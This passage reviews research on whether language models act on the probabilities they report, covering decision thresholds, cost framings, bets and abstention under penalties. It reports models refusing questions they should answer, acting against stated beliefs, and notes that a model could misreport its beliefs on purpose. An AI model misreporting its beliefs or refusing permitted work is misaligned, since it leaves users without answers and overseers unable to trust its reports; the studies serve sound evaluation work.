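These results would mean little if the 16 replies were largely unrelated. To test this, Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the replies and used it to predict the others, in cases they had kept out of the fit. They predicted the 13 decisions from the three reports of likelihood, and the reports from the decisions. For highly capable models, the predictions put roughly 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the replies. Weaker models scored much lower.

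For the best models, the numerical report alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance performance of all the other replies combined. This is useful when running 16 prompts per decision isn't practical, although for weak models one report was a much poorer substitute. Smolin and Wilder also tried two richer versions of the statistical model, one with two hidden numbers per case and one with more flexible curves, but neither predicted noticeably better.

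A harder test is to predict replies to a kind of prompt that the fit has never seen. For this, all the prompts share one curve, which depends on how far the belief is from the threshold τ that the prompt implies:

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{act}) = \alpha + \beta\,[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau)]$$

Smolin and Wilder fitted this curve to two of the three framings and used it to predict the third. They then did the same with domains, and finally held out a framing and a domain together. For the most capable models, the concordance index stayed close to 1 and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. For weaker models, the predictions were significantly worse than when the fit had included the same kind of prompt.

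This is good evidence that capable models respond to the size of the stated threshold, however the prompt expresses it, but not that they switch at the threshold itself. If a model always required twice the instructed odds, it would act at 33.3% when told 20% and at 18.2% when told 10%. The ranking of cases would stay the same and α would absorb the shift, so the predictions could still be nearly perfect.

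The good predictions don't settle what kind of thing z is, either. Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that to have beliefs, a model must be predictable in the way a roughly rational agent is. A model that looked only at a patient's age could give 16 replies that fit one hidden number very well, but its opinion about the patient would be badly informed. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model's report leaves out nothing relevant that its choices reveal, and its choices move consistently with the report, then on the cases tested the model is indistinguishable from a near-rational chooser who holds the reported belief. They say meeting both conditions is closer to failing to refute the report than to proving it, since a sophisticated model could misreport on purpose.

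This uncertainty matters little for judging whether a model follows the threshold it is given. A tester needs a number that works as a proxy for the belief across prompts, and z does that well for capable models.

### Where the fitted thresholds fall

Smolin and Wilder plot the fitted thresholds for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B (an open model from Alibaba) and GPT-5.6 Terra. They don't publish a table of the values, so the models can be ranked but the exact gaps between them are unknown. GPT-5.6 Terra comes closest to the instructed thresholds, and the weaker the model, the less closely it follows them. In the weaker models, the threshold also depends on the framing and is often higher when acting means placing a bet. These differences are largely absent in the strongest models.

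The distance between a fitted threshold and the instructed one depends on the scale of the reports. If a model correctly acts at 20% but habitually reports 30% for the same patients, the fitted threshold is 30%, even though the error is in the reports. Choices alone couldn't resolve this. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, uses simulated choices to show that a statistician can recover how consistently a chooser follows expected utility but can't estimate its beliefs and utilities well, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. Smolin and Wilder avoid this problem by tying z to the reports, so any distortion in the reports also distorts their thresholds.

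Differences between framings are more reliable than the fitted thresholds themselves, because the fits for the explicit threshold, the bet and the error costs all use the same reported probability, z. If a model reports probabilities that are too high, all three fitted thresholds shift together. So if its threshold is 20% under an explicit rule and 35% for the matching bet, the scale of its reports can't explain the difference.

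Wording might explain the higher threshold for bets. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* uses one template for each framing in each domain, and models can be very sensitive to phrasing. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told models to answer a question only if their confidence exceeded a threshold. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B declined to answer fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. They then tried 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma declined to answer more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. A single template could therefore make a model appear to ignore a rule that it would follow if worded differently. The higher threshold for bets is less likely to be an accident of wording if it recurs across domains,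 because the surrounding text differs, but testing several paraphrases of each framing would be a better check.

The lowest thresholds are also hard to measure in two of the domains. About half of the Werewolf targets are werewolves. A sensible player will rarely put a target's chance of being one below 5%, so few cases can show where the model switches decisions. In a related analysis, Smolin and Wilder dropped 15 of 351 combinations of model, domain and prompt because one of the two decisions appeared fewer than six times among the held-out cases.

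### A shifted threshold and a noisy one

A fitted threshold is the midpoint of a curve, and two models whose curves have very different midpoints and slopes can break a rule equally often. Suppose two hypothetical models are told to act at 20%. One has a gentle curve centred on 20% (β = 1), and the other has a steep curve centred on 30% (β = 8).

| Belief | What the rule requires | How often the noisy model acts | How often the shifted model acts |
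|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back | 31% | almost never |
| 25% | Act | 57% | 12% |
| 50% | Act | 80% | 99.9% |

The noisy model screens almost a third of the patients it estimates to be at 10% risk and misses a fifth of those it puts at 50%, but a plot of fitted thresholds would show no error. The shifted model makes nearly all its mistakes on patients between 20% and 30%, and a user who knew about the shift could correct for it by stating a lower threshold. For the noisy model, the user could ask several times and take the majority answer, which would help if the answers for the same patient vary. Majority voting would make the shifted model worse, because it would leave nearly every patient at 25% unscreened.

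Smolin and Wilder's main data contain one reply per prompt and case, so a gentle slope could have two causes. The model may give different answers about the same patient when asked repeatedly, or it may treat two patients with the same z differently, for instance because one is older and screening sounds more appropriate. Voting across repeated replies would fix only the first problem.

A gentle slope also makes the fitted threshold less certain. The threshold depends on α/β, so an error of 0.2 in α can move it from 20% to 27% when β is 0.5, but only to 20.4% when β is 8. Smolin and Wilder find that weaker models have flatter and noisier curves, so some of the scatter in those models' thresholds may come from estimation error. A consistent difference between bets and explicit rules would be harder to explain by estimation error.

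Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, offer some evidence that noise and shift are separate traits. They fitted similar curves to six models that flew a simulated drone, triaged patients and invested money. In each task, the models reported their assessment of the risk and then chose how cautiously to act, without being given a threshold. Five of the models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks, but the order of their slopes changed from task to task. The sixth, Grok 4, was the least cautious with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Five models is a small sample, and caution was measured as an area under the curve, which isn't wholly independent of the slope. Still, the result suggests that many models have a default level of caution that an instructed threshold has to change.

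### Why would a model demand better odds for a bet?

The betting prompt doesn't ask for risk neutrality, so risk aversion could justify a higher threshold for bets, and this explanation can be tested.

Take a chooser who has 10 points and values any total by its logarithm, a standard way to model risk aversion. It accepts a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 only if the probability of winning is at least

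$$\frac{\ln(10/9)}{\ln(14/9)} \approx 23.8\%$$

Now suppose that the same chooser loses 1 point for a false alarm and 4 points for a missed case. It acts when the probability is at least

$$\frac{\ln(10/9)}{\ln(10/9)+\ln(10/6)} \approx 17.1\%$$

Risk aversion should raise a model's threshold for taking the bet above 20%, because declining is safe. With error costs, holding back risks the bigger loss, so risk aversion should lower the threshold for acting below 20%, or leave it at 20% if the model takes "cost" to mean how bad the error is overall. Risk aversion therefore cannot by itself explain a threshold well above 20% in both framings.

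Testing a wider range of thresholds would provide another check. All the thresholds in the study are at or below 33.3%, so a risk-averse model and a model that drifts towards a 50% threshold whatever the odds would both require a higher probability than the stated threshold before betting. A bet that wins a quarter of a point or loses 1 point, which has a threshold of 80%, would distinguish the two. A risk-averse model would require a probability above 80%, while a model that drifts towards 50% would bet at a lower one.

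Evidence from lotteries only modestly supports the risk-aversion reply. If a chooser weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains, its threshold for the 4-to-1 bet is λ/(λ + 4). Marks and Vollberg estimated λ at 0.88 to 1.59 across nine models, which would put the threshold between 18% and 28%. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Qwen3 models that reason before answering had a λ of about 1, which would leave the threshold at about 20%, the same as without loss aversion. Neither study used Smolin and Wilder's prompts, and loss aversion is only one form of caution, but a threshold far above 28% would need another cause.

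Models may also lack a consistent attitude to risk across questions. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment with 25,920 calls to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In one example, a business can pursue an 80% chance of a $300 job or a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. The model recommends pursuing the likelier job, but when asked in a separate session what each lead is worth, it puts the higher price on the other one. A model with a single fixed utility function would put the higher price on the lead it recommends. If a model's caution depends on how the user asks, "risk aversion" does little to explain why framing a decision as a bet raises its threshold.

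An earlier study, *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), found much larger conflicts between beliefs and bets. It asked seven models for the probability of events on the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's odds and asked them to bet. Even in the best setting, at most 79% of a model's bets were on the side its stated belief favoured, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini bet against their stated beliefs most of the time. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so a failure to understand betting doesn't explain the result.

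Smolin and Wilder's strongest models are newer than Pal and colleagues', which probably explains some of the contrast. Another important difference is that Pal and colleagues showed the models the market's odds only after asking for their beliefs, and told them the market was fair. A reasonable forecaster would treat those odds as evidence and revise its probability before betting, so some bets that seem to contradict a stated belief may follow from a revised one. Smolin and Wilder's bets are a cleaner test because they give the models no information about what other people think.

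Even so, the stakes could change the model's belief. If being offered a bet makes a model think the disease is less likely, the change would appear in the fit as a higher threshold, because z is shared. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues found that small models change their stated probabilities when payoffs appear, so this is a serious alternative explanation for a model like Gemma 3 4B.

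### The belief can change with the reasoning

Each of the 16 prompts asks the model to reason before it answers, and at the temperature Smolin and Wilder used, its reasoning differs every time. They tested how much this matters with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was. They then kept each piece fixed and asked the model five times for a probability that followed from it, which gave 750 probabilities per model and domain.

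About half of the variance between answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning the model started from, and the other half arose between answers that shared the same reasoning. This split doesn't show how large the variation is, but Sun and colleagues give some idea of its size in their own tasks. When they repeated the same situation, the standard deviation of the reported risk averaged 6.1% of its mean for GPT-5.2 and 20.2% for Qwen3-Max. For a reported risk of 20%, that would be about 1 and 4 percentage points. Four points hardly matter for a patient at 60% risk, but they can easily reverse a decision near the threshold.

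*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) is compatible with this, even though it describes confidence as independent of reasoning. It compares a model's average stated confidence on each question with and without reasoning, and that average could stay the same even if the confidence in any single run depended heavily on the reasoning. For example, five runs with reasoning might end at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, which average 30%, and the model might also say 30% if it answered at once.

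This variation can make a model appear to ignore a threshold it is following. Suppose a model is told to screen at 20%, and its reasoning about one patient leads it to 15% in half of its runs and 25% in the other half. It applies the rule correctly to its estimate in every run. A tester who takes the probability from one run and the decision from another will still find a mismatch in half of the pairs, such as a report of 25% paired with a decision not to screen. The same thing happens in the main experiment because the model reasons separately for each report and decision. The fitted curves are therefore probably flatter than the ones the model follows within a single run.

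Smolin and Wilder's second experiment with frozen reasoning supports this. They sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and collected all 16 replies after each one. Replies generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case, sometimes by a wide margin. Replies that followed different reasoning still predicted each other better than chance, so part of the model's assessment of a patient is the same in every run and the rest forms as it writes its reasoning.

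A claim that a model broke its decision rule is therefore fairest when the probability and the decision come from the same run. A tester can do this by holding the reasoning fixed or by asking for both in one reply. The single reply takes less compute, but the stakes are then already in the prompt when the model gives its probability.

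## When costs are stated, does the model's belief shift or does it misapply the costs?

A tester who asks for a probability and a decision in one reply can check whether they agree, but the stated costs may already have changed the probability. Suppose a model sees a machine's sensor readings and estimates a 25% chance of a breakdown. A second prompt repeats the readings and adds that a needless repair costs 200 and a missed breakdown costs 1,000, so the model should choose the repair if the chance of a breakdown is above 16.7%. The model decides against the repair. It may still have estimated 25% and misapplied the costs, or it may have lowered its estimate to 10% after reading the costs and then chosen correctly for that estimate. Using a calculator to apply the costs to the model's latest probability would correct the decision in the first case but not in the second.

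Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues designed their benchmark of decisions with unequal error costs to measure these two failures separately.

### Forty decisions about each case

The cases come from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions, student dropout and equipment failure. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues turned ten records from each dataset into short prose descriptions, making 200 cases. They combined every case with eight framings and five pairs of costs, which give thresholds of 9.1%, 16.7%, 50%, 83.3% and 90.9%. They posed each combination twice, for a total of 16,000 prompts. All 40 versions of a case describe the evidence in identical words and leave out the threshold.

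| Framing | What the prompt offers when the threshold is 16.7% |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Pay 100 to prevent a loss of 600 if the event occurs |
| Insurance | Pay a premium of 100 to cover a loss of 600 |
| Betting | Stake 100 to win 500 if the event occurs |
| Trading | Buy a contract for 100 that makes a profit of 500 if the event occurs |
| Contingency fee | Take 100 for certain, or 600 only if the event occurs |
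| Holding out | Sell now for 100, or wait for 600 that comes only if the event occurs |
| Loss ratio | A missed case costs 5 times as much as a false alarm |
| Utility ratio | Rightly acting earns 5 times as much as rightly holding back |

The two ratio framings include an instruction to choose the option with the lower expected cost or the higher expected reward. The other six framings only list payoffs, so without further instructions in the prompt, a cautious choice doesn't necessarily break a rule.

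### Measuring each failure

The reference belief is the average of the five probabilities a model gives before it sees any payoffs. Belief distortion error is the average absolute difference between the reference belief and the probability the model reports alongside its decision. Belief-conditional decision error is the share of decisions that don't minimise expected cost, calculated using the probability the model reports in the same reply.

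For example, suppose a model estimates the machine's chance of breaking down at 20%, 25%, 30%, 20% and 30%. The reference belief is 25%. The model then makes four decisions about the same machine:

| Cost of a false alarm : cost of a missed case | Threshold | Probability reported with the decision | Decision | Change from 25% | Decision fits the reported probability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 : 1 | 90.9% | 25% | Hold back | 0 points | Yes |
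| 2 : 10 | 16.7% | 25% | Hold back | 0 points | No |
| 1 : 10 | 9.1% | 65% | Repair | 40 points | Yes |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 60% | Hold back | 35 points | No |

The belief distortion error is (0 + 0 + 0.40 + 0.35)/4, or about 0.19, and the belief-conditional decision error is 2/4, or 50%. A tester who only compared the decisions with the reference belief would find one mistake, at costs of 2:10. The tester would miss the two errors at equal costs because they cancel out. The model raised its probability to 60%, which calls for a repair, but then chose not to repair, which is the right decision at the reference belief of 25%.

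A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the distortion error would be above zero even if the costs had no effect on its beliefs. The benchmark therefore includes a noise floor, the error that random variation alone would produce. If σ_C is the standard deviation of the probabilities reported with decisions and σ_A that of the estimates made without payoffs, then

$$\text{floor}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_C^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{5}}$$

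The 5 reflects the averaging of five estimates, and the factor √(2/π) converts the standard deviation of a bell curve centred on zero into its average absolute value. The excess distortion is

$$\text{excess}=\sqrt{\max(\text{error}^2-\text{floor}^2,\;0)}$$

If both standard deviations in the example were 0.10, the floor would be 0.087 and the excess about 0.17. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues treat the floor as a reference point and warn that subtracting it can't recover the true distortion.

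The measure uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether probabilities rise or fall. The direction matters because a model that raises its probability when missed cases are expensive, and also lowers its threshold, counts the same cost twice. The measure also doesn't isolate the effect of the cost figures, because the decision prompt adds a choice of actions and often a story about a bookmaker or an insurer. Comparing the probabilities a model reports under the five cost pairs, within one framing, would show how much the figures matter.

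### What small models do without training

The study covers six small models: Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and 12B from Google, and Qwen3.5 2B, 4B and 9B from Alibaba. Such models are useful when data must stay on site or each call has to be cheap, but their behavior is a poor guide to that of the strongest models. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues turned off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode so that the prompt controlled how much the model reasoned.

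The experiments used three kinds of prompt. The direct prompt lets the model give only a probability and a decision. The step-by-step prompt tells the model to estimate the probability, work out the expected value of each option and pick the better one. The third adds worked examples with other numbers. In one example, a 20% chance of losing 300 is an expected loss of 60, so paying 50 to avoid it is better.

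| Prompt | Models | Decisions that contradict the probability in the same reply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | All six | 25% to 50% |
| Step by step, with or without worked examples | Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, Qwen3.5 2B | 15% to 50% |
| Step by step | Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.5 4B and 9B | 5% to 8% |

The direct results look poor compared with those of a chooser that ignores the costs and acts whenever it believes the event is more likely than not. That chooser is wrong for two of the five cost pairs, or 40% of the time, if its belief is between 16.7% and 83.3%, and less often if its belief is more extreme. A model that mostly ignores the costs might therefore have an error rate of 25% to 40%, and a rate near 50% is no better than tossing a coin. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones with this prompt.

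Reasoning step by step helped the three more capable models a great deal. Size doesn't fully explain which models benefited, since Gemma 4 E4B has 8 billion parameters in total, about twice as many as Qwen3.5 4B. It is also unclear which part of the prompt helped. The step-by-step prompt lets the model calculate before answering, but it also includes an instruction to maximise expected value, which the direct prompt includes in only two of the eight framings. Some of the apparent errors under the direct prompt could therefore reflect risk aversion, although that is unlikely to explain error rates close to 50%. Adding "choose the higher expected value" to the direct prompt would help separate the two effects.

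The models' beliefs also shifted. Excess distortion was 0.16 to 0.24 with the direct prompt and 0.10 to 0.27 with the other two prompts. A shift of 0.2 would move a belief of 25% to 5% or 45%, and 5% is below the lowest threshold in the benchmark. So asking a model to reason doesn't reliably stop its beliefs from changing, even where it greatly improves how the model applies the costs. Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5 9B are partial exceptions because their beliefs were about as stable with step-by-step prompting as after fine-tuning.

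If a small model's probability estimate changes when costs are stated, comparing its choice with a probability it gave in a separate conversation can make it look as if the model misapplied the costs. A probability given in the same reply as the choice doesn't show that the estimate changed, so a tester needs both probabilities.

### When a cost is missing

A user may forget to say how bad one of the errors is. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested this by replacing one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. For a student at risk of dropping out, for example, the prompt still gives a loss of 1,000 for failing to help, but replaces the cost of needless help with a statement that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The model has to report a probability and whether the false-alarm cost, the missed-case cost, both or neither are missing. It should make a decision only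 if neither is missing.

With direct prompting, the models identified the right condition in only 11% to 43% of cases. Failing to notice gaps can't fully explain these scores, because half of the prompts contain both costs and a model that always answered "enough information" would score 50%. A model that scores 43% must get at least 14% of the complete prompts wrong, and one that scores 11% must get at least 78% wrong. So at least some of the models often reported a gap that wasn't there. Step-by-step prompting and worked examples helped more as the models got larger, but no untrained model scored above 87%.

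The test is easier than real use in one respect, because the prompt includes a direct question about whether a cost is missing and lists the possible answers. But it is also stricter than good judgement requires, because it treats every action as unjustified when a cost is missing, whatever the model believes. If the student has a 90% chance of dropping out and a missed dropout costs 1,000, helping is the better choice unless needless help costs more than 9,000. An adviser who knew that the help took 45 minutes could reasonably go ahead. Reporting the missing cost is still the right answer to the question in the prompt, but a model that also recommended helping wouldn't necessarily be reasoning badly.

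### Is the reported probability the one that guides the choice?

Belief-conditional decision error assumes that the probability a model reports is the one it acts on. If the model acts on something else, a mismatch between the report and the decision may show only that the report is a poor measure of the belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests for this without assuming anything about how the model weighs its errors. Yamin, Tang and colleagues gave four models descriptions of patients and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of a condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The models were GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The conditions were heart disease, diabetes, fever and infant colic, with 200 patients for each and five repetitions.

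The first test checks whether the decision carries information about the true diagnosis that the report leaves out. The decision does so in all 16 combinations of model and condition.

The amount of information the decision added to the reported probability varied widely. Yamin, Tang and colleagues trained one statistical model to predict the true diagnosis from the reported probability alone, and another to predict it from both the probability and the decision. Adding the decision reduced the squared error on average by about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high effort, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal effort, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The largest reduction was about 30%, for Llama on diabetes. The 95% interval for the reduction was entirely above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations.

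Random variation could account for part of this. The model works out its probability and its decision in separate conversations, so each is a noisy measurement of the same assessment. Combining the two can improve an estimate of that assessment even if the probability report leaves nothing out. Adding a second probability report instead of the decision would show how much of the improvement comes from averaging out noise. If the decision helped more than the second report, that would be stronger evidence that the reports leave something out.

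Correcting the models' calibration didn't solve the problem. Yamin, Tang and colleagues adjusted the reports to match how often patients were ill, without reversing their order, and the measured information that decisions added to the reports rose in 15 of the 16 combinations. This can happen because the adjustment can give different reports the same value, which discards information and leaves more for the decision to add. A well-calibrated report can therefore still be a poor guide to what the model will do.

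The second test asks whether the decisions change in a sensible direction as the reported probability rises. The study sorts the reported probabilities into five groups, from lowest to highest, and tries to assign values to the three actions so that the average value of the model's choices rises from each group to the next. Suppose ruling out the condition has a value of 0, deferring 0.5 and diagnosing 1. If a model diagnoses 10% of patients and defers on 20% in one group, the average is 0.20. If it diagnoses 30% and defers on 10% in the next, the average is 0.35, so the choices move in the right direction.

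In 9 of the 16 combinations, the average clearly rose at every step where the choices changed. In six, the results were compatible with no increase at one or more steps, and in one, Llama on fever, the choices moved in the wrong direction. The reports are therefore usually related to the decisions to some extent, even where they omit information.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues also checked whether the models' reported probabilities changed when the models were told they would be scored by squared error. They shouldn't change, because this rule rewards honest probabilities. Reports from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they ordinarily vary between runs, but Llama's changed by about 0.22 on average, more than twice their usual spread. This suggests that stronger models may have more stable beliefs than the small models in the cost benchmark, but stating a scoring rule for forecasts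 is a milder test than stating a cost for each action.

### Bets, searches and challenges

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against relying on reported beliefs. It is a revised version of the paper in which models often bet against their stated beliefs. The bets covered 366 forecasting questions.

The revised paper weakens the objection that the models may have learned from the market's odds. Its prompt includes a warning that the market is inefficient and may not reflect the true odds, and giving those odds some weight wouldn't reverse a bet anyway. If a model starts at 70% and the market is at 45%, any compromise is above 45%, so "yes" is still the better bet. "No" becomes better only if the model's belief falls below 45%. When the belief and the market's odds are almost equal, ordinary variation could move the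 belief past the odds, which may explain some of the mismatches.

The researchers asked each model to bet under two goals, maximising expected money and maximising its expected logarithm, and it chose the same side under both about 90% of the time. This suggests that something fairly stable determined the bets, but the reported probabilities didn't capture it well.

Two other experiments test only whether behaviour changes in the right direction. In one, models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a search tool when unsure. In the other, a user told the model its answer was wrong, and Pal and colleagues recorded whether it kept the answer. A consistent model should search less, and keep its answer more often, when its confidence is high. A score of 1 means the behaviour always follows this pattern, and 0 means no relationship. Most scores for searching were positive but well below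 1. When users challenged the answers, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.44.

How the researchers measured confidence could reverse the verdict. On a set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89, which looks almost perfectly perverse, when they read its confidence from the probabilities of the tokens for "true" and "false". It scored 0.64, which looks fairly sensible, when they asked each question 100 times and counted how often the answer stayed the same. The model's reaction to the challenges was the same in both cases.

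Pal and colleagues report average consistency scores of 0.61 for repeated sampling, 0.47 for token probabilities and 0.36 for confidence stated in words. These averages aren't a fair ranking of the methods because they cover different experiments. The sampling average comes only from the user challenges with three open models. Token probabilities average 0.41 for the same models and challenges, so sampling still looks better there, but that experiment didn't include confidence stated in words.

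Better calibration was only weakly correlated with better consistency (0.17 on average). The figure is very uncertain because it comes from seven models, but it fits the finding from the medical tests that correcting the calibration of a model's reported belief doesn't make it explain the model's decision any better. Good calibration is therefore not enough reason for a tester to choose a measure of belief, which also has to predict what the model does.

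### What a confidence report measures

When a model rates its confidence in its own answer, the rating may reflect whether it will stand by the answer more than whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence before learning that they could withhold their answers. The ratings separated the answers a model later gave from those it withheld better than they separated right answers from wrong ones. The average difference was 0.16, with separation measured as the chance that a randomly chosen answer from one group has a higher rating than one from the other. Confidence calculated from token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two separations.

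This could happen even if the rating were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 70%, its ratings would predict its choices perfectly, even though some answers rated 90% would be wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted which answers the model would withhold (median score 0.64), but it predicted which answers were right no better than chance (0.49).

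Tests of compliance benefit from a rating that is close to whatever drives the choice, but that closeness also makes agreement between the two less informative. If "90%" partly means "ready to give this answer", a model that reports 90% and then answers may seem to have compared a probability with a threshold when it has not. A better test is to change the threshold while keeping the question and the earlier rating fixed, because a compliant model must then make different choices with the same rating.

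An experiment on a model's internal activity suggests that its level of confidence can cause it to answer or abstain. Kumaran and colleagues found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that separates high-confidence from low-confidence answers, and pushed the model's activations along it. The model declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7% under the strongest push towards high confidence. However, they defined confidence as the gap between the model's best answer and the option to abstain, so the push may have acted partly on the model's preference for abstaining, and not only on how sure it was of its answer.

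A reported probability can also be useful when the model doesn't use it to decide. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering difficult questions as the penalty for errors rose. They lost many points that they would have kept if they had answered only when their reported confidence was above a simple cut-off.

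## Do models decline to answer when wrong answers carry a stated penalty?

A tester can't tell a model how likely its answer is to be right, so the model has to judge this for itself. Most benchmarks give it little reason to act on that judgment. Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the usual scoring gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure outscores an equally knowledgeable model that admits its doubts. Because developers choose and tune models partly by these scores, they in effect reward models for guessing.

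Their remedy is to state the confidence target or the penalty in the question. This is also a good test of whether models follow the stated rule, because the same model should guess freely when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer more often when the penalty is large.

### Telling the model how it will be marked

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the proposal in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and tried it on four models. They also corrected the preprint's mistaken penalty for a 75% threshold.

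In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were given the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. The prompts offered 0, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer if the model abstained. These rewards imply the same confidence thresholds for answering as penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The scores below use the penalty scale, on which a model that always abstains gets zero.

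| Model | Score at a penalty of 1, scoring not mentioned | Scoring stated | Scoring stated, plus a consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Kalai and colleagues found that telling the models how answers would be scored raised every model's score when the penalty for a wrong answer was 1. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But they didn't abstain nearly enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

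A negative score means that the model's accuracy on the questions it answered was below the threshold. At a threshold of 90%, for example, fewer than 90% of each model's answers were right. This may be overconfidence, as Kalai and colleagues call it, but a model would get the same score if its confidence was below the threshold and it answered anyway. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't collect confidence estimates from the models.

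The consistency check, in which the model answers the question twice and abstains if its answers disagree, raised every model's score at every penalty. This suggests that the models could get more information about which answers were unreliable than they used when answering once, although the check also requires extra computation.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how much a stated scoring rule can change abstention. GPT-5 mini declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring, but 1.5% when the prompt said that errors carried no penalty. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. However, the zero-penalty prompt tells the model never to abstain, which is much easier to follow than "abstain if you are less than 75% sure".

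### Questions that no belief can justify answering

An earlier test did not measure confidence, but it included payoffs for which the right choice hardly depends on confidence. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to six models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families. The prompt listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, which always scored zero, and told the model to score as high as possible.

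In one setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Refusing was therefore better than answering unless a model was certain of its answer, and even then it was no worse. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. They had little reason to be certain, because their scores imply that they got only about 37% to 57% of these questions right.

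Some models also refused questions they should have answered. If a right answer earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 1, the threshold for answering is a 20% chance of being right. Every question had four options, so the most likely option always has at least a 25% chance of being right, and a model should never refuse. Some models still refused some questions, even when a wrong answer lost no points.

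Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause. Wu and colleagues removed the question and kept the payoffs, so the model either picked one of four boxes or declined to play. They wrote 100 paraphrases of this gamble. When the payoffs never justified picking a box, the models now declined 93% to 99% of the time.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the models have the skills they need but fail to combine them. To decide well, a model has to answer the question, estimate how likely the answer is to be right, and weigh the expected points, while in the gamble it only has to weigh the expected points.

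But the gamble also gives a model a much stronger reason to refuse than the exam question does. Picking a box blindly loses 0.75 points on average when a win earns nothing, while answering a question with 95% confidence loses only 0.05. An exam question also prompts an answer in a way that a gamble doesn't, which fits Kalai and colleagues' account of how developers reward models. Telling a model its chance of being right on an exam question would help show whether it fails to combine skills or answers out of habit.

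Wu and colleagues' remedy, prompt chaining, comes close to this. They ask the model the question in one prompt, ask how confident it is in its answer in the next, and in a third ask it to weigh the expected points and decide whether to answer. The table shows the six models' average scores on GPQA, where a perfect score is 1.

| Points for right / wrong | Threshold | Scoring not mentioned | Scoring stated | Prompt chaining |
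|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −8 | 88.9% | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |
| 1 / −4 | 80% | −1.59 | −1.52 | −0.94 |
| 4 / −1 | 20% | 0.346 | 0.341 | 0.304 |
| 8 / −1 | 11.1% | 0.410 | 0.400 | 0.364 |

At high penalties, stating the scoring rule helped a little, and splitting the steps across separate prompts helped a lot. Listing the same steps in a single prompt brought no consistent gain, so separating the steps seems to matter more than listing them. The models also reasoned explicitly about expected points more often when the prompts were separate. In one sampled reply without that separation, the model was 95% confident and faced a penalty of 8. Answering had an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points, but the model concluded that the possible loss outweighed the gain.

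Chaining lowered scores at low penalties. The prompt that doesn't mention scoring gives the model no option to refuse, so the model always answers. That is already the best policy when penalties are low, so adding an option to refuse can only lose points. GPT-4o mini accounts for about half of the average drop at 4 / −1.

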